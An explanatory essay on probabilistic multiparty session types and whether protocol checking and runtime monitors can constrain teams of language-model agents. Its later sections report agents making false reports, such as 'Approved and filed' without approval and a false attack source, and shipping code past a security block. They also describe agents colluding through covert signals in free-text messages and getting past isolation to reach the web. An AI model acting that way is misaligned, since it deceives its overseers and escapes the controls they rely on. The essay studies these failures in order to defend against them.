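The real program does far better than the guaranteed 0.69. Its user starts at 1 and sends each answer back as the next number, so the first 255 requests are below 256 and cannot fail. The server has a 0.1 chance of upgrading the calculator on each of them. The session reaches a risky request only if the server fails to upgrade on 256 chances, which has probability 0.9^256, or about two in a trillion. The types do not record where the numbers start, so the scheduler may treat every request as large. The guarantee is correct but nearly useless here, and a designer who gets a low figure can't tell whether the program or the abstraction is at fault.

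### How fast the check runs

Junge and colleagues built a tool called Prose, which translates local types for PRISM and returns the three results. They also built a prototype that infers the types from programs. On a laptop, eleven of their twelve test cases took between 0.6 and 0.7 seconds from start to finish. The twelfth, dining philosophers, took about 1.3 seconds. In this problem, philosophers sit in a ring, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat and flips a coin to decide which fork to try first.

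| Case | Reachable states | Time | Deadlock freedom | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buyers who bargain | 15 | 0.61 s | 1 | 1 |
| Login protocol (OAuth) | 19 | 0.61 s | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Less reliable calculator | 43 | 0.63 s | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Ten-participant worker pipelines | 1,222 | 0.64 s | 1 | 1 |
| Three dining philosophers | 19,579 | 1.26 s | 1 | 0 |

The login protocol shows why both figures are needed. It connects with probability 0.6 and then completes the login with probability 0.6, so its probability of liveness is 0.36. When it fails to connect, two participants exchange retries forever while the others wait. This is not a deadlock, so only cancelled logins, which have probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, reduce the probability of deadlock freedom. The philosophers never deadlock, but some fair scheduler can always leave a participant waiting forever.

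Most cases are small, so the time mainly reflects PRISM's overhead. A chain of workers that computes factorials tests scale better. Each worker requests a result from the one before it, multiplies it by its own number and passes it on. The worker succeeds with probability 0.7 if the number it received is below 100, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. If an error reaches the end of the chain, the session deadlocks.

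Junge and colleagues checked the programs both directly and through their types, for chains of up to 30 steps. The direct check has to store the actual numbers, and from n = 14 it ran out of its one gigabyte of memory. The check on types stayed within the memory limit but gives lower probabilities of success. For n = 5, no number reaches 100, so the true probability is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. In the types, the scheduler can still choose the worse odds for every worker except the first, which has no test to make, so the guaranteed probability is 0.7 × 0.5^4, or about 0.04.

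### What the method cannot yet do

The theory covers only synchronous communication. Queues and participants who join during a session are left for future work. Adding queues may be hard, since even the ordinary check without a global type is undecidable when queues are unbounded.

The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of participants, because the model has to track every combination of their positions. In practice, synchronous messages rule out most combinations. The ten participants in the worker pipelines have more than a million combinations, of which only 1,222 can occur.

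A more basic limit is that the theorems take the probabilities as given, so someone has to supply them. If a program flips a coin itself, the probability is in its code. A network's failure rate has to be measured, and the probabilities of a language model's choices are even harder to estimate. The result can be sensitive to errors in these inputs. If the probability of a critical error in the calculator were 0.10 instead of 0.05, and that of a correct answer were 0.05 lower, the guaranteed probability of deadlock freedom would fall from 0.69 to 0.53.

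The types also handle uncertain probabilities awkwardly. A program that sends to p or q with equal probability fails to type-check against a type that leaves the choice between p and q open, even though that type allows everything the program can do. Junge and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their subtyping. An older approach by Bogdan Aman and Gabriel Ciobanu suits rough estimates better because it puts ranges of probabilities on the choices in a global type. It checks that programs conform to those ranges, but it gives no bounds on deadlock or liveness and has no implementation.

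The closest alternative is probabilistic refinement session types, which Qiancheng Fu, Ankush Das and Marco Gaboardi published in 2025. As Junge and colleagues describe it, that system lets probabilities depend on a parameter, so one check can cover a whole family of protocols, and it can also bound expected costs. It builds on two-party types whose logic guarantees deadlock freedom, so it rejects any session that deadlocks even occasionally. It would also reject the server that is either healthy or degraded, because the protocol continues differently after `ok` depending on the flip. For dining philosophers it needs an extra process to coordinate the forks, whereas in the multiparty version each fork simply waits for either neighbour. The 2025 system is the better choice for a designer who wants expected costs for a protocol that never deadlocks, but of the two, only the multiparty types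 can bound how often a protocol fails.

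## Do the guarantees carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent here is a program that passes text to a language model and carries out the actions the model returns, such as editing a file or writing to another agent. The argument for giving such agents session types has three premises. First, agents that work together coordinate by sending messages. Second, some of their failures concern the order of the messages, who receives them, or who is waiting for whom. Third, a checked protocol rules out those failures regardless of the model's reasoning. The first premise is clearly true of current systems. The second needs evidence. The third holds for messages sent in the wrong order or to the wrong recipient, but only partly for waiting.

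### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own container and private documents, and a relay carried messages between the agents. A protocol could exclude several of the twenty kinds of failure they found. Lead agents often filed the final document before receiving the replies they had requested, and this got worse as teams grew. The software connecting the agents could not tell a pending request from a deadlock. In one release task, the security agent answered BLOCK because a package was malicious, but the release engineer shipped the code anyway. If a protocol had allowed `ship` only after a `pass` from the security agent, a monitor could have stopped the release as a violation.

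Other failures were unrelated to order. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In a contract negotiation, one agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where it should have been. Shekkizhar and colleagues do not estimate how common each kind of failure is.

*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams that write software into unclear specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. Misalignment made up only 9 to 12 per cent of the failures in the unmodified teams, and that category covers more than the order and recipients of messages. According to *ToMAS* (2026), it includes agents that misjudge what others know or intend, and agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine what they have learned. The percentages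 are also imprecise because several causes can interact in one failure, which is why *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label for each failure.

Mao and colleagues then gave each agent explicit inputs and outputs, typed the messages, and added a state machine that let work advance only after verification. On the software-writing tasks, total failures fell by 13 to 70 per cent. Their system has no projection and no proof, and they did not test the three measures separately, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the protocol. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of seven multi-agent frameworks by Mert Cemri and colleagues. That study found that simple changes to prompts or protocols did not fix the failures and that the agents needed better "social reasoning".

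*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models for deadlock on the dining philosophers problem. When all the philosophers acted at once and could not talk, between 25 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 90 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the runs deadlocked, compared with 13 per cent when philosophers moved at random. With Gemini, three rounds of discussion before each move reduced the rate to zero, as did a prompt that fixed the order for picking up forks. One round of discussion barely helped. These models are no longer current, but the result supports the idea that the rules around a model can matter more than the model. It is weaker evidence for session types, because the philosophers compete for forks and need not exchange messages. The benchmark also counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody can eat, even though a philosopher could still put one down.

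Current standards for connecting agents don't fill this gap. The best known is A2A (Agent2Agent), developed by Google. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A standardises tasks, the messages about them, the artifacts they produce, and a card that describes each agent. A task passes through states such as submitted, working and completed. This gives two agents a common vocabulary for one piece of work, but it doesn't specify which of several agents must answer before another may act, or which agents must be told about a rejection. Message parts can be free text, so checking their form reveals little about their content. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such standards, including A2A, and found that compliance checks and policy enforcement were widely absent. Two of the nine let agents negotiate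 new message formats while they run, which is hard to reconcile with checking a protocol in advance.

### A model has no code to check

Take a protocol with three agents. Author sends Reviewer a draft, Reviewer approves or rejects it, and Author tells Publisher what to do:

```
Author → Reviewer : draft(string).
Reviewer → Author : { approve.        Author → Publisher : release(string). end,
                      reject(string). Author → Publisher : withdraw. end }
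```

A language model has no lines of code that a type checker could compare with Reviewer's local type. It computes its output from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which messages it will send. Designers can get around this in two ways.

One is to keep the model away from the channel. An ordinary program does the sending and receiving, and calls the model only for its judgement:

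```
text = receive draft from Author
verdict, reasons = ask_model(text)      # verdict is approve or reject
if verdict == approve:
    send approve to Author
else:
    send reject(reasons) to Author
```

This program passes the check against Reviewer's local type. The check depends only on the sort of values `ask_model` returns, as with any other function. If the model produces something else, the surrounding code must call it again or use a default value. If the model never returns, Author waits forever. The theory assumes that local computation finishes, which here depends on the model and the servers that run it.

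The other way is to let the agent write its own messages and put a runtime monitor between it and the network. The monitor checks each message against the next action in the agent's local type. If they match, it forwards the message and advances the type; otherwise, it blocks the message. If Author sends `release` before Reviewer has answered, the monitor blocks the message and Publisher never receives it. The monitor works without access to the agent's weights or source code.

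Yoshida and colleagues worked on monitors long before language models could act as agents. *Asynchronous Distributed Monitoring for Multiparty Session Enforcement* (Chen, Bocchi and colleagues, 2011) models large applications with "possibly untrusted endpoints". Each monitor gets a specification projected from the global one, so no central monitor has to watch all the traffic. *Monitoring networks through multiparty session types* (Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) develops a fuller theory for networks in which different institutions supply the programs, with monitoring as a complement to checks before execution. A recent tool called NEST moves the monitors into the network. According to the conference talk *Enforcing Session Protocols at the Network Level Using NEST* (ECOOP, 2026), the tool can block faulty traffic before it reaches the receiving machine.

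Yoshida's group, the Mobility Reading Group, has also worked on multiagent systems. Its *Research Grants* list includes "Turtles: Protocol-Based Foundations for Distributed Multiagent Systems", which ran from November 2016 to October 2022. For most of that time, "agent" meant an autonomous program of any kind.

A monitor can block a wrong message, but it cannot make a silent agent respond. Suppose it blocks Author's early `release`, and Author stops, treating its work as done. Every message that got through followed the protocol, yet Publisher waits forever. So monitoring preserves communication safety and the order of messages, but it may not preserve deadlock freedom or liveness. The monitor can report the error to the agent and let it try again, which helps only if the agent does so. The designer can also set a time limit and treat a silent agent as crashed, using the crash branches of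 the fault-tolerant types. But the agent may only be slow, and the monitor would then have to block whatever it sends later.

### Deriving the agents from the protocol

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, keep the model from directly handling messages between participants. In their system, ZipperGen, a developer writes one workflow for all participants in a language based on message sequence charts, a telecommunications standard for showing who sends what to whom. Model calls, tool calls and human decisions are treated as actions, which are functions with typed inputs and outputs whose inner workings are outside the theory. Projection then produces a program for each participant. A workflow can require a person's approval before a tool call, and projection preserves that order.

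This projection never fails on a well-typed workflow because every choice has an owner, which announces its decision to every other participant that appears in either branch. The projection therefore needs no merge. In the book purchase, where Buyer1 could not know whether to pay, ZipperGen would automatically add the missing message from Buyer2. The drawback is extra traffic, with up to one message per other participant for each decision.

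Bollig and colleagues proved that the programs do what the workflow describes, apart from the added announcements, and that any partial run can continue to a complete one. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The result covers workflows that end and assumes that loops stop. They leave for future work the case where a model call never returns.

ZipperGen also lets a language model write the workflow during a run. In a small test, six older models had to write workflows that split an arithmetic calculation among three calculator agents. The whole result had to be 0 if a division by zero occurred. Each model had ten trials, with up to eight attempts in each. Three models never produced a workflow that passed the syntax and type checks, and the other three produced 28 in total. All 28 ran to the end, but six gave the wrong number because they set only the division to 0 instead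 of the whole result. The checks guaranteed the coordination, but not that the model had understood the task.

Bergenti, Egidi and colleagues (2025), in *Correct implementation of agent interaction protocols*, start directly from multiparty session types. Their agents are programs in Jadescript, a conventional agent language, and use no language model. An ordinary global type suits agent protocols badly because it fixes the participants at the start and lets none of them leave, so they add groups whose members all follow the same protocol and communicate only with a coordinator. In their example, a broker asks a group of agents whether they can do a job. Those that answer `notPossible` leave, and the broker continues with the rest. Bergenti and colleagues prove that the agents derived from the local types exchange messages as those types prescribe. The derived code handles only communication,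 and a programmer still has to write the code that makes the decisions. A language model could make them instead, as it does in ZipperGen.

*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) uses session types to control a language model that writes protocols. Given a local type, its system, Syntropy, produces subtypes that can safely replace it. For example, a program that collects updates from p and then q might accept them in the other order. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a reordering is safe, so Syntropy combines the model's drafts with a cautious checker. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it drops drafts that can no longer become a valid subtype, and it then checks each finished draft.

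With one of their fine-tuned open models, this raised the share of well-formed outputs that the checker accepts from 60.4 to 99.2 per cent. Across five models, the share ranged from 95.6 to 99.5 per cent. The checker sometimes rejects valid subtypes, so some of the rejected outputs may be valid. GPT-5.5, given the same prompts but no fine-tuning, produced subtypes for only 18 per cent of the test protocols, though nearly all of those were valid. The 18 per cent figure is a poor measure of ability, because every type is a subtype of itself and copying the input would have counted. The acknowledgements list ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, but in Syntropy the model is not a participant in the protocol.

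### Enforcing a protocol on one agent

The best evidence on enforcement comes from *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), which presents a Python library that gives a single agent a protocol as a state machine. In each state, the library offers the model only the tools that the protocol allows, and it rejects any other call before it takes effect. The library draws on session types for the idea of a typed conversation, and on an older technique called typestate for the idea that an object's state determines which operations are available. Sikaroudi also cites Bocchi and colleagues on monitoring untrusted participants. A check related to subtyping stops a specialised version of an agent from skipping steps in the original's protocol.

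The test used 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Concordat's protocol had two states. A message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" unlocked the tools that change bookings, and any other message locked them again. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back ("just do it and stop asking") the first time the agent asked for confirmation, and to agree only if it asked again.

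| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |

Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the same test for "yes" unlocks the tools and counts the violations. That test would also accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's failures are more informative. It never broke the rule with cooperative customers, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. In the first Haiku run, the benchmark also gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as expected.

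When blocked, the Concordat agent sometimes handed the customer over to a human. It did so in 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking. In the later gpt-4.1 runs, the Concordat agent handed over 7 customers and the standard agent 11, but the model had also changed, so the result can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

The experiment shows that a protocol can hold a language model to a rule under pressure. Because it has only one agent, one customer and no global type, it does not test whether projection helps a team of agents. Sikaroudi leaves multiparty protocols to future work.

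### A reviewer that approves without reading

Suppose Reviewer sends `approve` without having read the draft. The message has an allowed label, goes to the right recipient, and comes at the right time. Author then releases the draft and the session ends properly, so every guarantee has held even though the review was worthless.

The most direct reply is to use types that constrain values. Chen, Bocchi and colleagues already attached logical conditions to messages in 2011, and Bollig and colleagues point to an extension of the protocol language Scribble that verifies data. In such a system the approval might read:

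```
Reviewer → Author : approve(version, failed)
                    where version = hash(draft) and failed = 0
```

The hash is a short fingerprint of the text. Reviewer can no longer approve an outdated draft, or one for which it reports failed tests. But it can still compute the hash without reading the draft, and report zero failures without running a test. A monitor can only compare values that pass through it, so it cannot check whether Reviewer read the draft or whether the reported test results are true.

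A better reply is to give the check to a participant that doesn't need to be trusted in the same way, such as an ordinary program that runs the tests and sends Publisher the result. The protocol can then guarantee that the check happens before any release. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened only where a mechanism enforced it, such as an automatic comparison that failed a result because the numbers differed too much. Using a program works for anything it can test, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the draft's argument is sound, and adding more reviewers helps less if they all run on the same model.

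The example protocol also has a flaw that no type checker reports. Publisher receives messages only from Author, so an unmonitored Author can release a rejected draft. Reviewer should send its verdict to Publisher as well. Both versions project and are free of deadlock, because the theory tests whether the participants can carry out a protocol, not whether the protocol serves its purpose. Syntropy does not help either, since a safe refinement of a flawed protocol keeps the flaw.

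An agent with a harmful goal can follow a protocol perfectly. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' security scenarios, an agent had private instructions to cover up the source of an attack. It received proof of the real source and reported a false one. A designer can leave dangerous actions out of the protocol, as Concordat does when it withholds tools, but this doesn't prevent false reports, which have the same label as true ones. Pact, another recent protocol language, uses game theory to analyse agents' choices, according to Sikaroudi. That could show a designer where an agent would gain by lying, if the designer knows what the agent wants.

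Two agents can also coordinate secretly inside permitted messages, because a `string` can carry any signal they have agreed on. Fixed labels leave less room for such signals. Ten choices between two labels carry at most ten bits, apart from what the agents convey by timing. But agents use free text because they need to tell each other things that nobody listed in advance.

Finally, agents may communicate outside the monitored channel, through a shared file or a website. A safeguard is to isolate the agents so that the monitored channel is their only connection to the outside. Shekkizhar and colleagues isolated their agents this way, but some still got around the restrictions, for instance by reaching the web through a model provider's service when they had no direct web access.
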